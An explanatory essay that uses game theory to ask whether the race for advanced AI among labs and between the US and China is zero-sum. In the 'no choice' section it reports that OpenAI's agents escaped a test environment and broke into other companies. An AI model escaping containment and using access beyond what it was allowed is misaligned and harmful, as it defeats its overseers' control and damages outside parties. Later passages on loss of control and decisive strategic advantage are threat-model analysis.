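# Is competition over advanced AI zero-sum, and how does the answer change what competitors may do?

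## The competitors, their choices and the basic games

Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are competing to build ever more capable artificial intelligence (AI). People in the industry, in government and in the campaign for AI safety often describe this competition as a race, and many assume that it is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. A government that assumes this has little reason to discuss a joint slowdown with its rival, and some reason to consider secrecy or sabotage. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to state this assumption precisely and check it. Ethics also matters, because a move can be wrong even if it benefits the competitor who makes it.

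The debate concerns three rivalries. AI companies compete with one another, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The United States competes with China, and Volz and Metz (2026) write in the New York Times report *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* that both countries see the contest as decisive for military, technological and economic advantage. Safety advocates, who want to slow or restrict the technology, are at odds with its developers. It has become hard to separate advocates from developers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that a campaign once led by sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres now has champions among the labs' own co-founders and chief scientists. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition asking Washington to back an international system for slowing AI development.

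As of early December 2026, American companies have the strongest public models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on a composite index of model ability, the highest of 74 models, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra comes second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Estimates of how far China trails depend on who measures the gap and how. Western experts generally put it at around six months, Volz and Metz report, while *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gives a performance gap of about 3%. When Artificial Analysis (2026) changed several of the tests in its index in October, the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model (one that outsiders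 can download and run) grew from 3 points to 12. That open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which had not yet released it for download. The gap to the best open-weight model already available was 26 points. The American lead in hardware is clearer. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI.

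### What makes a contest a game

In game theory, a game has players, a set of options for each player, and a payoff for each player in every outcome their choices can produce. A farmer deciding whether to insure against hail can treat the weather as a matter of odds, but a company deciding whether to delay a model has to consider that its rival is also trying to guess what the company will do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes game theory from decision theory by this need to estimate how other players will reason.

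Payoffs represent what a player prefers, whether that is profit, national security or the survival of humanity. Players with unselfish goals can end up in the same trouble as selfish ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that when members of a group rationally pursue goals of any kind, all of them may achieve less than if they had not pursued them rationally.

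One option strictly dominates another if it leaves the player better off whatever the other player does. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only their own. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of game scenarios for testing language models, defines equilibrium in terms of best responses. An option is a best response if no other option would do better against what the other player is actually doing, and the players are in equilibrium when each is giving a best response to the other. An equilibrium can be an outcome that every player dislikes.

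### One pair of options, four games

Suppose two competitors, A and B, each choose once between racing and holding back. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible and accepting the added risk. Holding back means anything slower, including pacing, which limits the speed of development so that safety work can keep up. The table ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's rank first and B's second. The numbers are only ranks, so a 4 is better than a 2 but not twice as good.

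| Game | A's ordering, best to worst | Both hold back | Only A races | Only B races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | only A races > both hold back > both race > only B races | 3, 3 | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Stag hunt | both hold back > only A races > both race > only B races | 4, 4 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Chicken | only A races > both hold back > only B races > both race | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | 1, 1 |
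| Deadlock | only A races > both race > both hold back > only B races | 2, 2 | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects, each of whom does better by confessing whatever the other does, although both would do better if both kept quiet. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing strictly dominates for both players, so the prediction is that both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs. In a single round, even a sincere promise from B to hold back therefore gives A no reason to do the same, since A gets its best outcome by racing while B holds back.

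Each of the other three games differs from the prisoner's dilemma by one exchange between neighbouring places in the ranking.

If the top two outcomes trade places, so that A prefers holding back together with B to racing ahead of it, the game becomes a stag hunt. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985), a study of how states cooperate without a world government, describes hunters who can trap a stag if all of them keep their posts but lose it if one runs after a rabbit. The stag hunt has two equilibria: both hold back if each trusts the other to, and both race if they do not. B's promise to hold back now matters a great deal. If we treat the ranks as payoffs, A does better by holding back whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to hold back too.

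Swapping the two worst outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma gives chicken, in which joint racing is the worst outcome for everyone. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) illustrates chicken with the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, where two teenagers drive toward a cliff and the first to swerve loses. The expected result is that one side races and the other gives way, but the payoffs don't determine which. Each side therefore has a motive to look unwilling to give way, and if both take this too far, both end up racing.

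Deadlock swaps the middle two outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma ranking. Racing is still each side's best choice whatever the other does, but both sides now prefer joint racing to joint restraint. Both race, and neither would gain from a treaty to stop. Oye's example is a United States and a Soviet Union that both prefer an arms race to arms control.

An observer who sees two competitors racing cannot tell whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, since competitors race in both. They would accept a reliable joint slowdown in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a deadlock. Oye relays a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that scholars assume a prisoner's dilemma too readily, and that when they see conflict they should first consider that the parties may have no common interest to realise. Even in deadlock, though, A and B agree on whether joint racing or joint restraint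 is better, so none of the four games is zero-sum.

A verbal description of an AI risk is seldom enough to identify which game is being played. Cobben and colleagues associate races for more capable systems with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. But when they had a language model match 604 AI risks involving several actors to six standard games, the average risk fitted three of them. That figure is inflated because they told the model to be generous about fit. In a separate check, two people read 30 scenarios written to make the consequences of every choice clear, and they agreed on the game in 26. Most of the ambiguity therefore seems to come from unstated payoffs.

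Payoffs can also change. Oye, drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, gives the example of a state that buys defensive weapons instead of offensive ones. The state then has less to gain from a surprise attack, and its rival has less to fear. If the gain from acting alone falls below the value of joint restraint for both sides, a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Readers of a finished table can easily forget this possibility and the table's other simplifications: two players, one simultaneous choice, and no uncertainty about what either player wants.

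### One event in four frames

Before anyone can fill in a payoff table, someone has to decide who the players are, what their options are and what counts as winning. A frame is a description of a situation that specifies all three. For example, people at Anthropic and Google saw the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 as news that a rival had a stronger model than before.

Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI had the "#2 model", behind only Anthropic's, with Astra "overtaking" Gemini 4 Carbon. This describes the contest as a sports race in which the players are laboratories and the prize is rank. Google lost a place that day although its own model had not become worse, and a laboratory that slows down can only fall in rank.

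OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* is an example of market competition. It promotes the models for professional work, offering customers more output within their usage limits and businesses lower costs. In a market, buyers' choices matter, companies can compete on price, and several sellers can prosper together. The companies may also rank differently on value than on ability. In the Artificial Analysis comparison, OpenAI was second on ability but strong on value, because its models held most of the positions at which no competitor offered a higher score for the same cost per task.

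When people describe the competition as a war, the players are states and a company's model is a national asset. Volz and Metz report that some observers likened the September 2026 meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to a Cold War encounter during the nuclear arms race. In that war, Google and OpenAI are on the same side, and Astra's release strengthens both against China. The options also include measures that would look odd in a market, such as cutting off the enemy's supply of parts. According to Babic and Wong, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for controls on chip exports to slow China and make sure America wins.

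The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz saw a danger to everyone. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits the model with very high intelligence and very low wisdom, and calls this "a nightmare combination" at a time when AI is getting close to improving itself. On this view, the release matters because of what the system might do, and the outcome to avoid is a shared catastrophe, meaning one that is very bad for every competitor, whoever caused it. Holding back, which had no point in the sports race, becomes an obvious thing to discuss. Nuclear imagery can serve opposite purposes here. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who signed the petition, also used a nuclear comparison, but Gao's was to a runaway chain reaction, which has no winning side.

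Babic and Wong call the "AI race" a misnomer because a race has a prize that only one party can enjoy, whereas anyone can run the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek publishes. They think the competition is more like a stag hunt. Their argument holds for the use of models, but it is weaker when a competitor wants a military lead, since two rivals cannot both be ahead.

### Three questions inside "no choice"

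Competitors who race often say that they have no choice. This claim conflates whether it is possible not to race, whether not racing would be advantageous, and whether it would be morally allowed.

The petition's signatories accept, in Axios' account, that no laboratory can slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Taken literally, this would be false, because OpenAI has paused. In July 2026 its agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two other companies, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. How a laboratory came to be competing also matters. Oye remarks in a footnote that the drivers in a game of chicken "need not place themselves in the game", and governments can try to alter the payoffs they face.

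The signatories mean that slowing down alone would be a disadvantage, but whether that is true depends on the game. It is true in a prisoner's dilemma and in a deadlock. In a stag hunt, it depends on what the others will do. In chicken, it is false whenever the rival is certain to race, because giving way is then better than a collision. Some strategies would be advantageous but are out of reach. A worldwide slowdown, for example, might suit every company, but no company can bring one about by itself.

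Whether a strategy is morally allowed is a separate question. Even if a state can sabotage a rival's data centre and would gain from it, its citizens can still ask whether it has the right to. A company may judge that it ought to stop even though it will lose the lead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that benefiting oneself is not always wrong, and that morality does not always require people to sacrifice their own interests to benefit others. Moral concerns can be included in the payoffs, so that a player who hates breaking promises ranks any outcome in which it breaks one low. Dominance would then identify the option that best serves everything the player cares about, but it would still give the wrong answer if the player cared about the wrong things.

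## What zero-sum means and what it does not

A two-player game is zero-sum if the payoffs to players A and B add up to zero in every outcome, so an outcome worth 5 to A is worth −5 to B. In symbols, aᵢⱼ + bᵢⱼ = 0 for every i and j, where aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ are the payoffs to A and B when A picks option i and B picks option j. Bacharach (2018), in *Zero-Sum Games*, compares the place of these games in game theory to that of the twelve-bar blues in jazz, as an extreme case and a historical starting point. The technical meaning is narrower than the everyday one, which can cover any contest that is fierce or that only one side can win.

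### Constant-sum and strictly competitive games

Suppose two AI companies divide a market between them and care only about their percentage shares. Their payoffs always add up to 100, so the game is constant-sum. This hardly differs from zero-sum because, according to MathWorld's *Zero-Sum Game*, subtracting the constant from one player's payoff in every outcome gives a zero-sum game with the same incentives.

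The number zero has no special importance, because payoffs, like temperatures, have no natural unit or zero point. If we multiply all of B's payoffs by ten, B still prefers the same things, but the payoffs no longer cancel out. If we plot each outcome as a point, with A's payoff on one axis and B's on the other, the points of a zero-sum game all lie on a downward-sloping straight line. According to *Zero sum is a misnomer*, this remains true under any such change of scale.

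Under a third definition, which does not involve sums, a two-player game is strictly competitive if the players rank all outcomes, including gambles over them, in opposite order. *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2009) states this in terms of mixed strategies, which are rules for choosing at random among one's options. If both players change their mixed strategies, either both expected payoffs stay the same or one rises and the other falls.

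The game theorist Robert Aumann wrote in 1987 that strictly competitive games are zero-sum games if the payoffs are suitably scaled. Adler and colleagues could find no proof of this, and they found other writers who treated strictly competitive games as a wider class. They proved Aumann's claim for games with finitely many options. In every such strictly competitive game, A's payoff a and B's payoff b satisfy b = μ − λa, where λ is a positive constant and μ is any constant, so whenever A's payoff rises, B's falls by λ times as much. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) traces the idea back to 1957 and proves it in a more general form.

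The words "including gambles" are essential because, as Khan and colleagues warn, two sides can rank the definite outcomes in opposite orders without ranking the gambles that way. If A and B can each end up leading in AI, or can share the lead, each might value leading at 10, sharing at 9 and trailing at 0. They then rank the three outcomes in opposite orders, but both prefer sharing to a coin toss for the lead, which is worth only 5 to each. Two governments could therefore rank every possible result of an AI race in opposite orders and still both gain from a treaty that replaced a gamble with a compromise.

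### The minimax theorem and its consequences

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty on separate trains. Each must decide whether to get off at the next station without knowing what the other will do. Holmes wins if they get off at different stations, and Moriarty wins if they get off at the same one. Let winning be worth 1 and losing −1.

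If Holmes chooses a station and Moriarty works out which one, Holmes's payoff is −1. If Holmes tosses a coin to choose, his expected payoff is 0 whatever Moriarty does. If Moriarty tosses a coin, Holmes can expect no more than 0. Let x be the probability that Holmes gets off at the next station and y the probability that Moriarty does. Holmes's expected payoff is V(x, y) = −(1 − 2x)(1 − 2y), which is zero whenever either probability is one half.

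The minimax theorem extends this to every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options. John von Neumann proved it in a paper on parlour games, *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928), which the historical study *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* credits as the first proof. Let x and y now stand for the players' mixed strategies and V(x, y) for A's expected payoff. The theorem is:

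max_x min_y V(x, y) = min_y max_x V(x, y) = v

The left side is the most that A can guarantee itself even if B knows how A will randomise. The middle is the lowest payoff to which B can hold A, even if A knows how B will randomise. By the theorem, both equal the same number, v, called the value of the game. Each player can secure it without trusting the other or correctly guessing what the other will do. Aumann, whom Cai, Candogan and colleagues quote in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, considered this one of the few areas in the social sciences to offer a fairly sharp prediction.

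If the AI race were a game of this kind, diplomacy would be useless. Any agreement that made the United States better off than v would make China worse off by the same amount, so China would refuse it. As Bacharach puts it, there is "nothing for them to cooperate about". Promises and threats would be useless too. Schelling explains that they can matter only by connecting the two players' choices. Unless that connection is harmless, it puts one player at a disadvantage, and that player can break it by playing the minimax strategy, tossing a coin if necessary. Secrecy, however, would be valuable, as it is to Holmes.

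Harming the rival would also be the same as helping oneself. Since a = −b, anything that lowers B's payoff by 3 raises A's by 3. These payoffs include every consequence of an action. If A sabotages B's data centre and both end up worse off, perhaps because B retaliates, the game was not zero-sum.

These conclusions depend on there being only two players. If three companies divide a fixed market, the game is constant-sum, but two of them can gain at the expense of the third. Those two could benefit from an agreement, but each has to judge whether the other will keep it. Cai and colleagues studied a many-player version of zero-sum games and found that, unlike in the two-player case, different equilibria can give a player different payoffs, and an equilibrium strategy need not be the one that guarantees the player the most. Even if the contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were zero-sum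 in total, it could leave room for alliances.

### Contests that people mistake for zero-sum

A winner-take-all contest need not be zero-sum. Hunter Ash, a commentator quoted in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post from August 2026, wrote, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." Even if Ash is right about the prize, the competitors' total payoff can depend on how much they spend to win it. Suppose two companies have equal chances of winning a patent worth 10. If each spends 1 on the contest, their payoffs add up to 8, and if each spends 4, they add up to 2. One company gets the whole patent either way, but both would prefer the cheaper contest. Conversely, dividing a market can be constant-sum without a single winner.

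A negative-sum outcome is one in which losses exceed gains, such as a price war that leaves both sellers poorer. The sellers are not in a zero-sum game, because both would rather have avoided the price war. A negative total does not by itself give players a reason to cooperate; their choices must also be able to change the size of their joint loss. If two chess players each pay 1 to enter a match and then play for a stake, their payoffs add up to −2 however the match ends. That game is constant-sum, so once they sit down they have no reason to cooperate.

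Economists call a good rivalrous if one person's use of it prevents another's. AI chips are rivalrous, because a chip that is running OpenAI's model cannot run Google's at the same time. The two companies can still share interests, such as persuading the manufacturer to produce more chips or not bidding up the price.

A competitor's progress can also hurt its rival without making the contest zero-sum. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms, each earning profits at the rate exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α > β > 0. A firm earns less when only its rival advances. But when both advance by the same amount, both earn more, because each firm gains more from its own progress than it loses from its rival's.

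Whether a game is zero-sum depends on the players' payoffs, not on how they feel about each other. Two friends playing chess are in a zero-sum game if each cares only about winning, while two armies that hate each other usually are not, since both would prefer to avoid some of the destruction. Aggressive behaviour does not settle whether a game is zero-sum either. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, describes chess champions playing hard in a place where all the prizes are for checkers. Playing a lot of chess does not make it a chess tournament, and similarly, companies can race each other even if going fast is not in their interest.

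Inequality is different from opposition, though the two are easy to confuse because one side may come out far ahead in either case. If a large AI company licenses a start-up's software and gains 9 while the start-up gains 1, both are better off than without the deal. In the coin-tossing game, by contrast, Holmes and Moriarty have equal prospects but completely opposed interests. The United States has far more of the world's AI computing capacity than China, but we cannot infer from this whether a gain for one is a loss for the other.

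### Schelling's mixed-motive games

The background document for the 2005 Nobel Prize that Schelling shared with Aumann credits Schelling with turning attention away from zero-sum games such as chess. Schelling, an economist writing about nuclear strategy, thought game theory had mistaken its extreme case for the normal one. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he argues that pure conflict would arise in a war of complete extermination, "otherwise not even in war". He uses "winning" to mean gaining by one's own standards, whatever happens to the adversary. For example, a successful labor strike does not bankrupt the employer, and may never take place.

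Schelling places pure conflict at one end of a range and pure coordination at the other. If Holmes and Moriarty both win a prize for getting off at the same station, whichever it is, their interests coincide completely, and each wants the other to know his plans. In a game between these extremes, both win if they meet, but Holmes wins more at one station and Moriarty more at the other. Schelling calls this a mixed-motive game. The phrase refers to the players' relationship, which is partly a partnership and partly a contest, and not to any uncertainty about what each player wants.

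In a mixed-motive game, the players rank at least one pair of outcomes in opposite order and at least one pair in the same order. This suggests a simple test for any rivalry, which is whether both sides rank some outcome below another that they could bring about. One example is enough to show that the game is not strictly competitive and that no rescaling of the payoffs can make it zero-sum.

A rivalry can easily fail this test, because rivals seldom compete over just one thing. Suppose A and B both want a government contract and a consumer market. The contract is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, while the market is worth 1 to A and 3 to B. Each dispute alone is purely competitive, but together they leave room for a deal, because both prefer that A get the contract and B the market (3 each) to the reverse (1 each). Schelling notes in a footnote that two simultaneous pure conflicts allow negotiation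 unless the players trade off gains and losses at the same rate in both. A pure conflict also becomes a bargaining situation if a player can offer compensation or threaten damage that both would suffer.

Promises matter again in such games, even between enemies. A threat of massive destruction deters an enemy only if it carries an implicit promise not to destroy them if they comply. An enemy who expects to be attacked anyway has no reason to comply and may strike first.

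In the preface to the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling recalls a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had become a British defence minister. Strachey had always known that enemies could have interests in common, but until he read the book he had thought these interests were separable from the conflict, rather than part of the same structure.

### A shared catastrophe in numbers

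*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* presents a model in which the test gives a clear answer. Two competitors each decide whether to build superintelligent AI. If neither builds it, both get 0. If only one does, it wins unless it loses control of the system, which would be a catastrophe for both. If both build it, each has an even chance of finishing first. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1, and catastrophe is worth −9 to each side. Let p be the probability that whoever finishes first loses control.

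When both race, each competitor's expected payoff is (1 − p)(½ × 1 + ½ × −1) + p(−9). The first term is zero because each is as likely to win as to lose, which leaves −9p. The other rows of the table are calculated the same way. For example, a competitor that races alone can expect (1 − p) − 9p, or 1 − 10p.

| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff | Sum | Payoffs if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
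| Only A races | 1 − 10p | −1 − 8p | −18p | 0.5, −1.4 |
| Only B races | −1 − 8p | 1 − 10p | −18p | −1.4, 0.5 |
| Both race | −9p | −9p | −18p | −0.45, −0.45 |

If p is zero, every row adds up to zero, and those who call the race zero-sum are right. Any risk above zero breaks the condition, because both sides then prefer holding back together to racing together. This is true whether each side loses 9 in a catastrophe or any other positive amount D, since the sum is then −2Dp, which is below zero. It therefore holds even if, as one reader of the post objected, the gain from winning might equal or exceed the loss from catastrophe because the winner could shape the whole future.

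However, the game avoids being constant-sum only because A and B can both hold back, since all three outcomes in which someone races have the same sum. If the technology were certain to arrive at the same level of risk whatever A and B did, they could only compete over who got it first, and the game would be constant-sum despite the danger. Someone who believes in the catastrophe but thinks nobody can prevent or delay it may therefore still see the race as a pure conflict. A shared danger gives rivals a common interest only if at least one of them can reduce it.

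A common interest does not by itself give either side a reason to hold back. When the risk is 5% and B holds back, A gets 0.5 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races instead, A gets −0.45 by racing and −1.4 by holding back. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get −0.45, when both could have had 0 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, applies the same game. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result. In their model, a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits, but racing is still the only equilibrium when the risk is low enough.

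## What the competitors want: relative position, diminishing returns and a single winner

The payoffs in these models are assumptions about what the competitors want. A company that cares about profit and a government that fears attack may see the stakes quite differently. The same technology can therefore put one pair of competitors in pure conflict even if another pair could both gain from it.

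### When a partner gains more

Suppose a joint research programme would raise country A's AI capability by 10 points and country B's by 20. A would join if it cared only about its own gain, but refuse if it cared only about its position relative to B, because B would gain 10 points more. Political scientists call A's own gain an absolute gain and its gain compared with B's a relative gain, and they have long argued over which kind states pursue.

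In the 1980s, scholars such as Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued that states seeking absolute gains can cooperate without a world government if institutions help them rely on each other's promises. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, gave the realist reply. Realists stress that no higher authority protects states from one another, so a partner that keeps its word can still be a danger if it gains more and grows stronger. Grieco quotes the realist Kenneth Waltz, who wrote that insecure states must ask "Who will gain more?", since a state that gains twice as much as its partner may use the difference to damage or destroy it. Grieco calls states that think this way "defensive positionalists" because they fear falling behind, though they need not want to dominate anyone.

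Grieco cites studies suggesting that a European plan for monetary union broke down in the 1970s because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought West Germany was gaining disproportionately. Special subsidies later helped persuade Ireland and Italy to join the plan's successor, the European Monetary System. A partner that stands to gain more can therefore sometimes save a deal by giving up part of its gain.

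Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, objects that Grieco compares the partners' gains with each other but forgets to compare the deal with no deal. A state may hate that an ally will gain far more from an alliance, and still join if the alliance saves it from destruction by a common enemy. In an AI race, the threat of a shared catastrophe could have the same effect as a common enemy.

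The number of competitors also matters. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but much less when there are more. To see why, suppose each state subtracts the average gain of all the others from its own, and two states make a deal worth 1 to each. If there are no other states, each scores 1 − 1 = 0 and has no reason to make the deal. If there is a third state that gains nothing, each partner scores 1 − ½ = ½. With nine such outsiders, each partner scores 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. States that stay out of such deals lose ground to those that make them.

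In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco argued that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist case, and Snidal answered with a further proof. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, changed two of the assumptions. If states compare percentage gains, and if new states appear because old ones break up, concern for relative gains can still block cooperation under many conditions. The dispute matters less for the United States and China, because they are close to the two-state case, in which Grieco and Snidal agree that relative gains are an obstacle. It matters more for the AI companies, because there are several of them and a deal between two could put both ahead of the rest.

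### A coefficient for rivalry

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give a formula for how much a competitor minds its rival's progress:

Uᵢ = mᵢ − ψmⱼ

Here mᵢ is the competitor's own AI capability, mⱼ is its rival's, and ψ (psi) is the rivalry coefficient. The competitor ignores its rival if ψ is 0 and cares only about the gap between them if ψ is 1. The two competitors' payoffs add up to (1 − ψ)(mᵢ + mⱼ), so when ψ is 1 the total is zero in every outcome. The table shows the change in each side's payoff, A's first, when capability grows by 10.

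| ψ | Both grow by 10 | Only A grows by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 10 | 10, 0 |
| 0.5 | 5, 5 | 10, −5 |
| 1 | 0, 0 | 10, −10 |
| 2 | −10, −10 | 10, −20 |

With a coefficient of 0.5, the competitors are still rivals, since A's progress alone makes B worse off, but both gain from equal growth. With a coefficient of 2, each minds the other's progress so much that equal growth makes both worse off. The contest is zero-sum only when the coefficient is exactly 1.

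Grieco's formula, as Lieshout gives it, is U = V − k(W − V), where V is a state's gain, W is its partner's, and k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap. Rearranging this as (1 + k)V − kW and dividing by 1 + k, which does not change the state's preferences, gives the formula above with ψ = k/(1 + k). A k of 1 corresponds to a ψ of 0.5, and a k of 9 to 0.9. However large k becomes, ψ stays below 1, so even states that are very sensitive to the gap would gain from equal growth. The formula implies less concern with relative gains than Grieco's prose, where he describes states refusing deals that favour their partners. Lieshout makes the same criticism, using an example in which a state would gain 25 and its partner 60. If k is 0.7, the state's payoff is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it accepts the deal.

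Catalini and colleagues use their formula to argue that the AI arms race is a prisoner's dilemma. They assume that alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, slows the growth of capability, so each competitor cuts alignment to the minimum to avoid falling behind. But a competitor that slows down also loses some of its own capability, so it would race even without rivalry, when ψ is 0. When ψ is below 1, both sides prefer growing together to pausing together, so the game is a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The formula omits the danger from misaligned AI, which would give both sides a shared reason to pause.

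### When half is nearly as good as everything

Competitors may also differ in how much they value a second trillion dollars once they have the first. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, that AI could create so much wealth that fighting over it would make little sense. The title refers to Pareto-preferred outcomes, which leave at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

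Suppose A and B each hold half of one unit of resources. If the total grows by 50% and A takes 90% of it, B's holding falls from 0.5 to 0.15. If the total grows a thousandfold and A takes 90%, B still has 100 units, 200 times its original holding. Drexler gives a similar example, in which billionaires build starships and the poor "only have orbital spacecraft".

Drexler measures value by the logarithm of resources, so every doubling is worth the same. In base-10 logarithms, the thousandfold growth is worth 3 to A if it keeps its half, and taking 90% instead adds only about 0.26. A does better by settling for half if a fight for the larger share has more than about an 8% chance of leaving it with just its original half unit. If value were proportional to resources, A should accept a risk of up to 44%.

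The case for sharing is even clearer when the loser ends up with almost nothing. Take a total of 10¹² units, and let the loser of a fight keep one unit:

| How A values resources | Sure half | Even gamble between everything and one unit |
|---|---|---|
| log₁₀ of resources | log₁₀(5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 11.7 | ½ × 12 + ½ × 0 = 6 |
| Linear | 5 × 10¹¹ | ½ × 10¹² + ½ × 1 ≈ 5 × 10¹¹ |

With logarithmic value, the gamble is worth no more than a sure million units, a millionth of the total. A would have to be about 97.5% certain of winning before it preferred to fight. With linear value, A is almost indifferent at even odds, and a slight advantage would make it prefer to fight. As with the coin toss for the lead in AI, two sides with logarithmic value both gain by agreeing to share. The size of that gain depends heavily on what the loser of a fight keeps. If it kept a tenth of the total, the gamble would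 be worth 11.5 on the logarithmic scale, only slightly less than a sure half.

Models of international agreements contain the same choice, sometimes in a single number. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which is about chips that could help enforce such agreements, sets the value of cooperation at 1 and gives 2 as an example of what winning the race might be worth. If cooperation means getting half of everything, winning is worth 2 when value is linear. When value is logarithmic, winning is worth 12 ÷ 11.7, or about 1.03, so there is very little reason to break the agreement.

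People may be even easier to satisfy than a logarithm implies. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a later article by the same name, compares someone on $100,000 a year who might get $200,000 with someone choosing between $100 million and $200 million. Both doublings are equal on a logarithmic scale, but most people would care far more about the first. The difference matters because, on a logarithmic scale, raising one's share from 50% to 90% is worth 0.26 however rich the world is, so growth gives the competitors more to lose in a fight without reducing what they would gain by winning.

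Growth does not end disagreement over shares either. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a post written for politics students, argues that any division of a good is zero-sum, whatever benefits follow later. Its example is a 1993 agreement in which India and China reaffirmed their existing border. India received less than it wanted and China kept what it had, even if both enjoyed the goodwill afterwards. This is right about the division itself, but a government deciding whether to sign would also count the goodwill.

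Drexler's argument is weaker for goods that growth cannot multiply. Only one country can be the most powerful, and Drexler accepts that a desire for power over others remains a problem. His argument also relies on a claim he does not fully defend, that one actor's resources need not threaten another's security. A government that doubts this will keep worrying about relative gains however rich it becomes.

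### If there is only one winner

The case for sharing won't persuade a competitor that expects the winner to take everything and cannot be sure of a share. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological lead large enough for "complete world domination". An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes two ways AI might provide such a lead. A superintelligent system could cripple an enemy's military command with cyberattacks, or keep improving itself until no rival could catch up.

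Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues with little qualification in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, that those who had superintelligence would completely dominate those who did not. In Aschenbrenner's view, a country can fall behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles and still keep the military balance, but superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers. The Lowy Institute essay *Nuclear fallacy* calls the first developer's period of monopoly "near infinity" and concludes that both Washington and Beijing may launch systems they know to be unsafe, because each is more afraid of the other getting there first.

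Several writers doubt that a lead would last. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, says that competition in military AI has no end point and that knowledge about AI leaks because competitors copy and reverse-engineer one another's work. It adds that being first does not secure a market, because AI products show few network effects (the advantages a service gains from having more users). Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the military advantages would be real but that people overstate them, because enemies adapt and even a perfect intelligence would face many of the difficulties that make decisive victories between great powers rare.

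In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what exactly a country would be leading in. Dario Amodei has warned that a lead in AI would let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that drones also need minerals, factories, energy and trained units, and that one country may have the best model while another uses more AI in its factories. A lead matters if, for example, one side can launch cyberattacks on the other's weapons and infrastructure that the other cannot detect or recover from. Bauschard also thinks Amodei is inconsistent in warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that China would keep control of AI it used as a weapon.

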